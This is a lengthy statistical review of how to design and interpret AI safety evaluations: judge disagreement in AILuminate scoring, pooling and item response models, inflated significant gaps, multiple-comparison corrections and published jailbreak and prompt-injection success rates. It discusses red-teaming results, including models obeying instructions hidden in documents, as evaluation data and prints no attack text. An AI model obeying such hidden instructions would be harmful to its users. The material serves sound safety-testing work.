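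The ordinary formula misses this error because data from a single wording can't show how much results vary between wordings. In the first design, it gives a standard error of 3.0 points, and the resulting 95% interval would cover the true average over wordings only about 82% of the time. With 1,000 prompts and the same single wording, the formula gives 0.9 points, and coverage drops to about 43%.

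Messing found a similar pattern in simulations based on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. Language models judged the matches instead, and the target was the average result over three judges and five sets of instructions. When the test used one judge with one set of instructions, the ordinary 95% intervals had reasonable coverage of that average with 100 matches but included it only 78% of the time with 2,000, because more matches only brought the result closer to what that one judge would decide.

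If some wordings work unusually well on particular prompts, the formula would need another term, equal to the variance from this interaction divided by the number of different prompt-wording pairs. Three of the four designs include 100 such pairs, so the interaction would add the same amount to each of their variances. The second design includes only 20, so the interaction would add more to its variance and make it even less precise than the others.

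The wording term matters less for some questions. A tester who cares only about one template circulating online can drop the term, as with models treated as fixed. Messing also points out that a wording's average effect cancels when two models are tested on the same wordings. Unless wordings interact with models, using one wording therefore loses less precision when comparing models than when testing whether a model stays below a maximum success rate.

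### Fifty thousand verdicts on 141 responses

Messing carried out a study of this kind on the judging of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. It used 141 pairs of prompt and response from twelve hazard categories. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) judged whether each response was safe. Every judge used five versions of its instructions at three temperatures, and gave eight verdicts under each combination of settings. This took

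$$141 \times 3 \times 5 \times 3 \times 8 = 50{,}760$$

calls to the judges.

Disagreement between judges over particular pairs was the largest source of variance, at 43.9%. Two judges can report the same overall share of safe responses and still disagree about which responses are unsafe. Random variation between repeated verdicts made up about 28% of the variance, and differences between pairs within a hazard category about 18%. Differences between hazard categories and changes in a pair's verdict under different judge instructions each contributed about 4%.

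These shares describe a single verdict, so they don't directly show which cuts lose the least precision. Random variation is the second-largest source, but the full design averages it over 50,760 verdicts, and five more repeats would lower the variance of the overall safe rate by less than 0.1%. The design averages the judges' disagreements over only 423 combinations of pair and judge. According to Messing's projections, using one judge instead of three would raise the variance by 106%, while doubling the number of pairs would lower it by 38.7%.

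These projections also allow a rough comparison of cuts. Doubling the pairs halves the variance terms that depend on the number of pairs. If that removes 38.7% of the variance, those terms must make up 77.4% of it, and cutting the pairs to a third would triple them. The same reasoning puts an upper limit on the precision lost by dropping repeats.

| Cut to the full design | Judge calls saved | Increase in standard error |
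|---|---|---|
| 8 repeats to 1 | 88% | under 1% |
| 3 judges to 1 | 67% | 44% |
| 141 pairs to 47 | 67% | about 60% |

Messing also compared whole designs by cost. A moderate design cost nine times as much as the smallest and had a standard error 49% lower. The full design cost 120 times as much as the smallest but reduced the standard error by only a further 3%. The full design used 50,760 calls, so the smallest would have taken 423 and the moderate one about 3,800. Nearly all of the other 47,000 calls were unnecessary for estimating the overall safe rate, though they helped measure the components.

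Messing treated each of the 45 combinations of judge, instructions and temperature as a separate study, to see what a tester with only one configuration would have reported. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the full design's average in 36 of the 45 (80%). Intervals that also allowed for the choice of judge, instructions and temperature contained it in 42 (93%). The ordinary standard errors were 43% smaller on average.

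All 45 studies used the same 141 pairs as the full design, so the misses can't have come from an unlucky selection of pairs. But the studies are not independent, because each judge appears in 15 of them. With three other judges, the 80% could have been considerably higher or lower.

### How far the judging study generalises

Messing varied the wording of the judges' instructions and kept the tested models' responses the same. The small effect of that wording is therefore no evidence that the wording of an attack matters little.

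Some evidence suggests that wording can matter a great deal when it is part of the tested model's input. Messing cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed the same model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In Messing's own test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, four wordings gave similar results. Messing excluded a fifth because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off as a result. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of the final variance due to wording to 70%.

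The estimate of a wording component thus depends heavily on which wordings the tester counts as equivalent. Messing used paraphrases meant to leave the task unchanged. People write jailbreak attacks to change the model's behaviour, so the effect may well vary more from one wording to another.

Another limitation is that the percentages come from a linear model, which adds the effects of pairs, judges and instructions in percentage points. Messing considers this adequate for rates between 30% and 70%, but the safe rate in this study was 94%, and the simulations supporting the method did not cover rates above 90%. Messing also fitted a logistic model, which uses log odds and therefore magnifies small differences near 0% and 100%. In that model, the share due to judges' disagreements was 87% instead of 44%.

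Disagreement between judges ranks first among the components in both models, but random variation ranks second in one and fourth in the other, although Messing writes that the ranking is the same in both. The evidence for using several judges is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage. The same caution applies to jailbreak tests in which few attacks succeed.

The number of judges was also small. In a follow-up, Messing split nine models into three groups of three and had them judge 24 of the benchmark's pairs. Disagreement over particular pairs made up 23.8% of the variance for the original trio, 28.3% for three open-weight models, and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing concludes that the disagreement does not arise from mixing strong and weak judges. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that stronger judges generally disagree more,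 because one unusual judge in a group of three could make this share large.

The decomposition also leaves out errors that a judge makes more often on one tested model than on another, and averaging over judges doesn't remove errors they all share.

### When some runs cost more than others

Messing's cost figures count calls to the judges, but a new pair also needs a new response, and a tester may have to run an expensive attack to get it. Suppose a response costs *a* to produce and each verdict on it costs *b*. Write σ_b² for the variance between responses and σ_w² for the variance between different judges' verdicts on the same response. If *m* judges each give one verdict, a response contributes a variance of σ_b² + σ_w²/*m* and costs *a* + *bm*. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when the product of these two quantities is smallest, which happens at

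$$m = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\times\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

In Messing's data, disagreement between judges and random variation together contributed about four times as much variance as the differences between pairs. The formula therefore gives two judges per response if a response costs the same as a verdict, and about six if it costs ten times as much.

The formula also gives the best number of attempts per prompt. If the variance is 0.05 between prompts and 0.04 between repeats, the best number is one for a hand-written template and about 20 for GCG, whose search takes roughly 512 times as much computation as one response.

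In general, a cut loses little precision if the test already averages the affected component over many levels, or if the resources saved are used to add levels of a component that contributes a lot of error. Halving a component's number of levels doubles its term in the formula, so the cut adds as much variance as that term contributed before. In the fourth design of the wording example, reducing five wordings to one while keeping the 100 prompts raises the standard error from 3.3 to 4.4 points and may save almost nothing, since writing another template takes a few minutes.

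A tester who can collect only one verdict per response can also divide the responses at random among several judges instead of giving them all to one. This averages out differences in how strict the judges are overall. In a comparison of models, the same judge should score every model's response to a given prompt, so that a strict judge doesn't end up with more of one model's responses.

### How large a pilot

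Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, which comes to at least 450 calls. A smaller version with two wordings and three repeats takes 180 calls, and Messing considers it enough to show roughly which component is largest. A 450-call pilot on one cell would use about 9% of the 4,800-run budget in the earlier example.

The 450-call pilot uses a single judge, so it can't detect disagreement between judges, which was the largest component of variance in Messing's own safety study. A tester who uses language models as judges should include at least two, preferably more. The judges can score the same responses, so adding judges requires more verdicts but no more attacks.

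Messing tested a larger pilot on a different task, in which judges assessed the political leaning of responses. The pilot used 30 items, three wordings, three temperatures, three judges and five repeats, which took 4,050 calls and cost $16. The full study took 54,000 calls and cost $75 for each of two scoring methods. When judges chose the more conservative of two responses, the pilot predicted the full design's variance to within 5.8%. When they rated responses on a five-point scale, its prediction was 25.5% too low. In both cases it correctly identified the most useful changes to the design. The pilot was a subset of the full data, so its predictions were not tested on new items.

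A pilot with three wordings also gives a very rough estimate of the wording component. Messing's simulations show the estimate is nearly right on average, but a single pilot can be far off. If the wordings' success rates follow a bell curve and everything else is measured perfectly, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. A tester who sees little variation among three wordings shouldn't assume the component is negligible, especially since adding a few more wordings to the main test costs little.

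A tester who can't run a pilot may be able to reuse the components from an earlier test. Messing simulated this with one low-noise and one high-noise model. The predicted variances were off by 55 to 59% when the low-noise model's estimates were used for the high-noise model, and by 127 to 154% when the high-noise model's estimates were used for the low-noise model. But the change that looked most useful was the wrong one in only 9 to 13% of simulations. Reused components can therefore help a tester decide what to cut, but the confidence intervals should come from data on the model being tested.

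## Can a statistical model make up for runs that were never made?

Cutting a test leaves some cells with only a few prompts and perhaps some with none. A statistical model can estimate the success rates in these cells from results elsewhere in the test. On average, its estimates are often closer to the truth than those from a handful of prompts. But the model assumes that each cell resembles the others, so its estimates are less reliable for unusual cells, which are often what safety testers are looking for.

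### Borrowing from similar cells

Suppose attacks succeed on 3 of 10 prompts in one cell, while the average rate in similar cells is 5%. Partial pooling combines the two rates into an estimate between 5% and 30%, so the tester doesn't have to either accept the result from ten prompts at face value or ignore it.

The tester first describes the rates in similar cells with a distribution, here Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 1/20, or 5%. This is the prior for the thinly tested cell. Adding the 3 successes to its first number and the 7 failures to its second gives Beta(4, 26), with a mean of

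$$\frac{4}{30} = \frac{10}{30}\times 30\% + \frac{20}{30}\times 5\% = 13.3\%.$$

The prior has the same weight as 20 prompts, so it outweighs the ten the tester ran. With 30 successes in 100 prompts, the estimate would be 25.8%.

The estimate moves further when similar cells differ less from one another. Beta(5, 95) also has a mean of 5%, but it describes cells that are much more alike, and it would lower the 30% to 7.3%. A hierarchical model estimates this spread from the data, which works well only if the test has enough cells.

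Partial pooling pulls each cell's estimate towards the group average, an effect known as shrinkage. This reduces the average error because most cells with surprisingly high results are ordinary cells with an unlucky draw of prompts. If the true rates follow a Beta(1, 19) distribution, raw rates from ten prompts per cell have a typical error of 6.7 percentage points, and partial pooling reduces it to 3.9. Matching that without pooling would take 30 prompts per cell.

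### The cell that does not fit

The 13.3% estimate is good for the average cell with 3 successes in 10, but too low if this cell's true rate is 30%. In that case, pooling raises the typical error from 14 points to 17, and nearly all of that error makes the model look safer than it is.

Suppose the tester investigates every cell with an estimated rate above 20%. Raw rates pass that threshold at three successes in ten, so the tester will catch the 30% cell 62% of the time. Pooled estimates pass it only at six successes, which lowers the chance to 5%. Raw rates also produce false alarms, but a cell with a true rate of 5% has only a 1.2% chance of causing one. With 48 such cells, that is about one false alarm every two tests, and the tester could rule it out by running a few more prompts.

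The tester can avoid much of this problem by looking at the whole distribution instead of its mean. Under Beta(1, 19), only 1.4% of cells have a rate above 20%. After 3 successes in 10, the probability that a cell's rate is above 20% rises to 14%. That is a good reason to run more prompts in that cell, even though the best single estimate of its rate is 13.3%.

A prior that allows for outliers also helps. Suppose the tester expects the success rates of 19 cells in 20 to follow Beta(1, 19), and the rate of the remaining one to be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. Six successes in 10 then give an estimate of 56%, compared with 23% under Beta(1, 19) alone.

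Outliers matter because an attacker who can find the most effective settings will use them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that most jailbreak attacks have adjustable settings, such as the number of conversation rounds, and that success rates vary substantially between them. It proposes reporting how far the best setting's rate is from the average. An estimate pulled towards the average therefore understates the danger.

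Real success rates may also not follow a Beta distribution. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, attempts succeeded nearly every time for some requests but rarely for many others. A single Beta distribution can't have that shape. The curve the study fitted with the SABER approach didn't match even the measured rate it was meant to start from, so the study drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts.

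### Hierarchical models of whole evaluations

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute present software for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models, which group repeats by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broader domain. Estimates at each level use information from the level above. The researchers say the method gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

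Their examples test that claim only weakly. One compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model gives a range of 44% to 49% for the coding score, and the ordinary formula gives 44% to 50%, so pooling barely changes the result. Their low-data example uses GAIA, which has 165 tasks for AI agents, and each AI model attempts each task ten times. But the full data set has 11,650 observations, and they do not hold back any results to test whether the method can predict them.

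The GAIA example shows why the assumed distribution matters. On most tasks, the agents either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own chance of success drawn from a Beta distribution, fitted these results better than a plain binomial model. Attack results can have the same all-or-nothing pattern.

Copying the priors from these examples can be risky when a test has few responses. In two of the three, the prior for how much domains differ has a scale of 0.1 in log odds, and a shift of 0.1 moves a rate of 5% only to 5.5%. With thousands of responses, the data override this prior. But if a cell has 3 successes in 10 and the group average is 5%, a spread of 0.1 would pull the cell's estimate from 30% down to about 5.1%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the priors before fitting the model, which should reveal the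 problem.

Their rule for equivalence, which treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, is also risky in small tests. The interval for Beta(4, 26) runs from about 4 to 27%, so it would contain the interval of a model with 20 successes in 200. The tester would then declare the two models equivalent mainly because one had so little data, a problem that setting an equivalence margin in advance avoids.

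NIST compared mixed models with simple averages, using simulations and the results of 22 language models on three ability benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's summary, *New Report*, shows that the best method depends on whether the tester wants to know accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions or on similar questions. For the fixed GPQA-Diamond questions, the simple average gave intervals that were too wide, because its standard error includes the chance variation from drawing those questions. The simple average gave valid intervals for accuracy on similar questions, but averaging several trials per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. All the methods gave similar accuracy estimates.

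The mixed model gains this precision from extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulty. NIST says the model is more efficient "when well specified", and that testers can check some of the assumptions. The comparison is good evidence that a statistical model can give more precise estimates from results already collected, but it doesn't show that one can predict how well an untested attack would work.

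### A hundred templates from a few hundred runs

Item response theory goes further and predicts individual runs. It comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who answered different questions. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. When θ equals *b*, the probability of a safe response is 50%. Once a tester has estimated *a* and *b* from earlier models, a few responses from a new model are enough to estimate its θ and predict its other responses.

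*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version to study prompt templates, the different wordings a tester can use for the same question. Its method, PromptEval, gives each template a strength and each question a difficulty. In its basic form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two.

PromptEval spreads the runs evenly across templates and questions. At each step it picks a template with the fewest runs so far, then picks a question with the fewest runs from those not already tried with that template. After the runs, it fits the template strengths and question difficulties to the results, predicts every missing run, and combines the predictions with the real results to estimate each template's score.

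Maia Polo and colleagues checked PromptEval against complete results, including those for 15 open models run with 100 templates on the MMLU exam questions. With 200 runs for 100 templates, each template is tested on two questions, so its raw score can only be 0, 50 or 100%. PromptEval's estimates of the distribution of scores were much closer to the complete results than estimates from raw averages. According to the paper's abstract, the estimates for 100 MMLU templates are accurate with as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full. The conclusion gives a range of two to four templates across benchmarks.

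The method could estimate the median template's score from about 200 runs, but it usually needed more to estimate the scores of the best and worst templates. This is a serious limitation in a safety test, because an attacker would look for the template that works best.

### Results on safety benchmarks

Two studies from 2026 applied item response theory to safety tests and checked it on models left out of the fitting. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used adaptive testing, which chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier responses. It used correlation to measure how well a short test reproduced the full test's ranking of ten held-out models. A correlation of 1 means that both tests rank the models in the same order.

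| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts used | Adaptive selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Six well-chosen prompts did very well on AIR-Bench, but random prompts did just as well on HarmBench. On a fourth benchmark, SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.9 with fewer prompts than any other method. These correlations also don't measure how accurately a test estimates failure rates, since a test can rank ten models correctly and still underestimate how often each one fails.

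*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in the scores themselves, using eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. On three benchmarks, choosing ten prompts adaptively gave 18 to 34% lower error than choosing ten at random. With 50 prompts, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight. Adaptive selection therefore helps most when an evaluation uses very few prompts.

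They also found that safety is not a single trait. One factor explained 47% of the variance in models' abilities across the benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more of HarmBench's harmful requests tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. A statistical model that gives each tested model a single θ can't represent both tendencies well.

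Neither study predicted how a model would respond to an attack it had never faced. Other researchers have fitted related statistical models to jailbreak results. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) used a Bayesian mixed model to study how attack success depends on the target model, the language, the form of the prompt and the attack strategy. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) predicted attack success from the gap in general ability between the attacking and target models. But no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have hidden all the jailbreak results for some model-attack pairs and checked whether partial pooling or item response theory could recover them.

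### What has to be true

A prediction for an untested cell depends on the link function, which sets the scale on which the statistical model adds effects. Suppose an attack raises the success rate on one AI model from 50% to 73%, and a second AI model has a rate of 10% without the attack. The predicted rate for the second model under attack is 33% if effects add in percentage points and 23% if they add in log odds. The tester has no results for that cell to show which prediction is right.

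The prediction also assumes that interactions are few or simple. A basic item response model assumes that if one template works better than another on one question, it works better on all of them. An additive model of attacks likewise assumes that an attack that works better on one target model works better on all of them. If the design has aliased two effects, the model can separate them only by assuming that one is zero.

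Whether a result is missing must also be unrelated to what it would have been, once the statistical model accounts for what the tester observed. Adaptive testing meets this condition because it chooses prompts using only recorded responses, but gaps caused by timeouts may not meet it.

Finally, a new model has to respond to prompts much as the earlier models did. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their prompt parameters are specific to the models they tested, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results don't show that the same prompts will remain informative for future models. Both studies chose their held-out models at random, so those models were no newer than the ones used for fitting.

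### Hiding cells to check the predictions

A tester can check many of these assumptions by hiding some results, fitting the statistical model to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. The jailbreak table of Nguyen and colleagues has only eight attacks and three models, so a tester can repeat this check for every cell. An additive model predicts each hidden cell from the same attack's results on the other two models and the target model's results under the other seven attacks.

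| Estimate for the hidden cell | Typical error over 24 cells | Estimate for PAP on Vicuna (measured: 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average under the other attacks | 23 points | 40% |
| Additive model | 23 points | 54% |
| Halfway between these two | 21 points | 47% |
| Three prompts run in the cell | 21 points | 100% |

The additive model is no better on average than ignoring the attack. It predicts a rate of −26% for translation on Llama 2, which a log-odds scale would have prevented. Averaging the two predictions, a crude form of partial pooling, lowers the typical error slightly but makes the estimate for the weakest cell worse than the additive model's. Running three prompts in the missing cell would give an estimate about as accurate as the best of these predictions. With only three models in the table, there is little data to fit the additive model, so it may do better on a larger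 table.

When a tester hides some results to check a statistical model's predictions, the hidden results should resemble the ones the tester wants to predict. Hiding a few prompts from each cell (one attack on one model) makes the task too easy, because the rest of the cell shows how that attack works on that model. The tester should hide whole cells to check predictions for untested pairs, and hide the newest models to check predictions for future models. Hiding completed runs can't show what the timed-out runs would have produced.

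The check should also cover the model's prediction intervals. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) fitted mixed models to AI judges' verdicts, froze the models and then collected 100 new batches of verdicts. The models' 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of 36 measured quantities, which described how a judge's verdicts depend on its earlier verdicts in the same batch. This is a good result, but even if the 36 quantities were independent, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 98%. Both misses involved the same judge.

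Such checks can easily miss rare exceptions. If two of the 48 pairs in the budget example are unusually weak and the tester runs a random half of the pairs, there is a 24% chance that the tester runs neither weak pair. The model could then predict every hidden cell well and still be badly wrong about those two pairs.

Running a few prompts in every pair protects better. Five prompts in each of the 24 pairs that plan D skips would take 120 runs, or 2.5% of the budget. If attacks succeed 30% of the time in one of those pairs, five prompts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. The tester can then run more prompts in any pair where an attack succeeded.

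## Which conclusions does a reduced test overstate, and which can it support?

A tester who runs five prompts in each of many cells will get some surprising results by luck. This does little harm if the tester then runs more prompts in those cells. But testers sometimes publish these results without retesting, and a result that stands out in a small test is, on average, larger than the true effect.

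### Why significant gaps are too large

If two models have true attack success rates of 20% and 10%, and each is tested on its own 50 prompts, the measured gap has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points and must exceed 13.9 points to be significant. The true gap is 10 points, so a tester will report a significant difference only after overestimating the gap by more than 3.9 points, and a tester who measures it exactly will report none.

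If the true gap is δ, the significant gaps in the right direction average

$$\delta + SE\times\frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}, \qquad c = 1.96-\frac{\delta}{SE},$$

where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at *c* and 1 − Φ(c) is the area under it beyond *c*. In the example this gives 18.3 points, nearly twice the true gap.

| Prompts per model | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap (true gap: 10) |
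|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 13.9 points | 18.3 points |
| 100 | 52% | 9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| 200 | 81% | 6.9 points | 11.2 points |
| 400 | 98% | 4.9 points | 10.1 points |

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call the factor by which a significant result overstates the effect the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power, and they find that it becomes a problem when power is below about 50%. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) reports a ratio of about 2.9 at 13% power.

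Giving both models the same prompts reduces the exaggeration. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, significant gaps on 50 shared prompts average about 14 points instead of 18. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) likewise found that exaggeration in classifier comparisons grew as test sets and true differences shrank and as the two systems agreed on fewer items.

When the true gap is very small, a significant result can also be in the wrong direction. With true rates of 12% and 10% and 50 prompts per model, only about 6% of tests are significant. In those tests, the measured gap averages about 15 points, more than seven times the true gap, and the less safe model appears safer in 18% of them.

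Even with a large sample, a significant result can exaggerate an effect or get its sign wrong. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people in which 56% of the first children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggests that the true difference is well under 1 percentage point. If it were a full point, a significant result from this study would still be about eight times too large on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

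Tests of rare harms are in a similar position. Suppose the true rate of a harm falls from 1% to 0.5%, and each rate is measured on a separate sample of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. The measured drop is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 1.05 percentage points, which is more than the original rate.

Confidence intervals can mislead readers who see only the significant results. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that the intervals of such results contain the true value too rarely when power is below 50%. In the example with rates of 20% and 10%, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true gap 91% of the time, compared with only 41% when the rates are 12% and 10%.

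The bias comes from reporting only statistically significant gaps, so a paper that reports every gap it measured avoids it. For a result already selected for significance, Gelman and Carlin recommend a design analysis. The researcher takes a plausible effect size from outside evidence, such as earlier studies, and calculates how much a significant result from this design would overstate it. Using the measured effect size instead would defeat the purpose, because it may itself be overstated.

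### Fifteen comparisons at once

Six models make 15 pairs. If all six are equally safe and the 15 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-0.95^{15} = 54\%.$$

The tests overlap because each model appears in five of them. With separate prompt samples of equal size, this overlap lowers the chance to about 37%, still far above 5%.

Holm's method, published in 1979, lowers the chance of even one false positive across the 15 tests to at most 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/15 = 0.0033, the next with 0.05/14 = 0.0036, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Only the results before that point count as significant.

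Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/15, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/15, and so on. The largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular sense, and comparisons between pairs of models don't strictly meet that condition.

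Suppose the three smallest of 15 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.008, and the rest are above 0.05. One result is significant under Holm's method, and three are under Benjamini and Hochberg's. Holm's is the better choice if a single false claim would do damage, as when a paper names one model as safer than another. Benjamini and Hochberg's suits screening for differences to check later. A tester who makes only one comparison, chosen before seeing any results, needs neither method.

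Correcting for multiple comparisons also requires more prompts. To detect a difference between 20% and 10% with 80% power, a tester needs about 357 separate prompts per model at the 0.0033 threshold, compared with 197 at 0.05.

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues disclose this problem in their own results in *Enmo Safety*, a draft paper from November 2026. They tested a harness, a layer of instructions and filters around a model that leaves the model unchanged, by running six models with and without it on 225 attack prompts and 75 harmless ones. With the harness, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 12.9% to 7.1% on MAI Code 1.1 Flash (p = 0.035) and from 10.2% to 3.6% on Gemma 4 31B (p = 0.036). They state that these were two significant results among eighteen uncorrected tests, and that the pattern across models matters more than either p-value.

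If the harness had no effect and the tests were independent, eighteen tests would produce two or more significant results about 23% of the time. The p-values for the other four models were 0.210, 0.238, 0.648 and 1.000. Even if the tester corrects only for these six comparisons, neither significant result survives Holm's method or Benjamini and Hochberg's. Holm's requires a p-value below 0.0083, and Benjamini and Hochberg's would require the second smallest to be below 0.0167. The pattern across models is not strong evidence either. The unsafe rate fell on five models and rose on one, and six coin tosses split at least that unevenly 22% of the time.

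However, the p-values seem to measure something different from the rates printed beside them. In an earlier round on GPT-5.3-Codex, Khan and colleagues count 10 prompts that the harness fixed and 3 that it broke, a net gain of 7. Unsafe responses fell from 5 to 4, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 10 to 4, so the test appears to count both kinds of error.

Gemma's result for unsafe responses alone is stronger than the paper claims. Unsafe responses fell from 23 to 8 on the same 225 prompts, which gives a p-value of at most 0.011 under the exact McNemar test, however many prompts drew unsafe responses both with and without the harness. If at least one prompt did, the result remains significant after Holm's correction across the six models. It would take at least four such prompts for the result to remain significant after correction across all eighteen tests. Each model ran only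 once under each condition, so a second run could change the counts.

### The best of eight attacks

Suppose eight attacks all have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries each on a separate sample of 50 prompts. The highest of the eight measured rates averages about 16%, and the lowest about 4%. A paper that presents the highest-scoring attack as a new attack with a 16% success rate overstates its true rate by 6 percentage points because of chance.

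Using the same 50 prompts for all eight attacks reduces this bias, because an easy set of prompts then raises every rate together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the attacks' results, the highest rate averages about 14%. The tester can remove the bias by rerunning only the top-scoring attack on 50 new prompts. The new rate averages 10%, and the rerun adds only an eighth to the number of runs. The tester should report the second rate, or at least both rates separately, because averaging them would bring back some of the bias.

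The error is more dangerous when a developer picks the best of eight defences, because the chosen defence looks safer than it is and the developer may rely on it. The same happens with any choice made on the test data, such as which system prompt, model version or judge to use.

Khan and colleagues rejected one version of their harness because it raised the number of unsafe responses from Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2 to 3 on a development set. On 215 new attack prompts, that version did best on GPT-5.3-Codex, with no unsafe responses compared with 4 for the version they had kept. They still did not adopt it, and said that it needed testing on more unseen prompts. This seems right, because a difference of 4 unsafe responses to none has a p-value of at least 0.125, even before allowing for the choice among several versions.

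### What a small test can settle

A reduced test can still support a claim that a vulnerability exists. If one attempt gets a model to give working instructions that it should withhold, the model has the vulnerability, however many other attempts failed. Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio. If the procedure for finding and confirming a success has a 5% chance of a false positive, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the vulnerability by 1/0.05 = 20.

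Someone does have to read the response, because the judge can wrongly record a success. In one round of Khan and colleagues' tests without the harness, the judge recorded that GPT-5.3-Codex had obeyed 18% of the instructions hidden in documents. Most of the recorded successes they examined for that model, from tests under the harness or with the documents marked as data, were summaries that only mentioned the hidden instruction. After correcting the judge, they found no successes in the next round, which used new prompts. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for any new attack or defence, and checking by hand wherever possible when an attack makes many attempts.

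Finding that a vulnerability exists also gives little information about how often it occurs. One success in 50 prompts has a Wilson interval of 0.4 to 10.5%, so the vulnerability could be rare or fairly common.

Small paired tests can also detect large differences. Niloy and Rahaman tested the same 20 prompts with and without their safety reminder, and successes fell from 10 to 2 with the reminder. The paired p-value is at most 3.9%, however many prompts succeeded both times. The size of the drop remains uncertain, and the faulty rule for judging success is a bigger concern than the small sample.

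Beyer and colleagues argue for larger datasets but also present arguments against their position. They point out that small tests are faster and that a carefully chosen sample can stand in for a much larger set. One study approximated models' scores on more than 15,000 MMLU questions using only 100 of them. They add that machine learning has progressed despite flawed measurements. For example, image generation advanced rapidly even though researchers have long criticised its standard metrics.

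That argument is good for research, where other groups can retest a promising attack and drop it if it fails. It is weaker for a decision to release a model, which the developer makes once, on the evidence available, and which might come before anyone has repeated the test.

### What developers and testers publish

In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, dating from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None gave the information on clustering that a reader needs to interpret such a rate.

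Even exact counts can be incomplete. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card doesn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can calculate the share of prompts that failed at least once but not the share of responses that failed, which is closer to what users experience.

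Some documents from 2026 report the counts readers need to calculate confidence intervals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on a study in which people did biology and chemistry tasks with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, and in another 14 of 16 did. The 95% Wilson intervals are 57 to 93% and 64 to 97%. These are probably too narrow, because participants seem to have worked in teams and teammates may well give similar answers. The UK AI Security Institute also reports a count for its simulated network, "3 of 10 attempts", which allows the same calculation.

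Results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, often reach the public as percentages. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes this comparison from the card for Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Scenarios per model needed to tell it from Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
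| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | about 9,800 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | about 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | about 44 |

The last column applies the formula for separate samples and 80% power to the card's quoted rates; its numbers are not from the card, and shared scenarios would lower them. A test of modest size could support the claim that Opus 5 is more robust than Muse Spark, but the claim that it is the most robust model depends on the 0.6-point gap to Mythos 5. The quoted comparison doesn't include counts or intervals that would settle the second claim. Its choice of rivals is reasonable, since it includes the most robust model from another developer and the most capable version of GPT-5.6.

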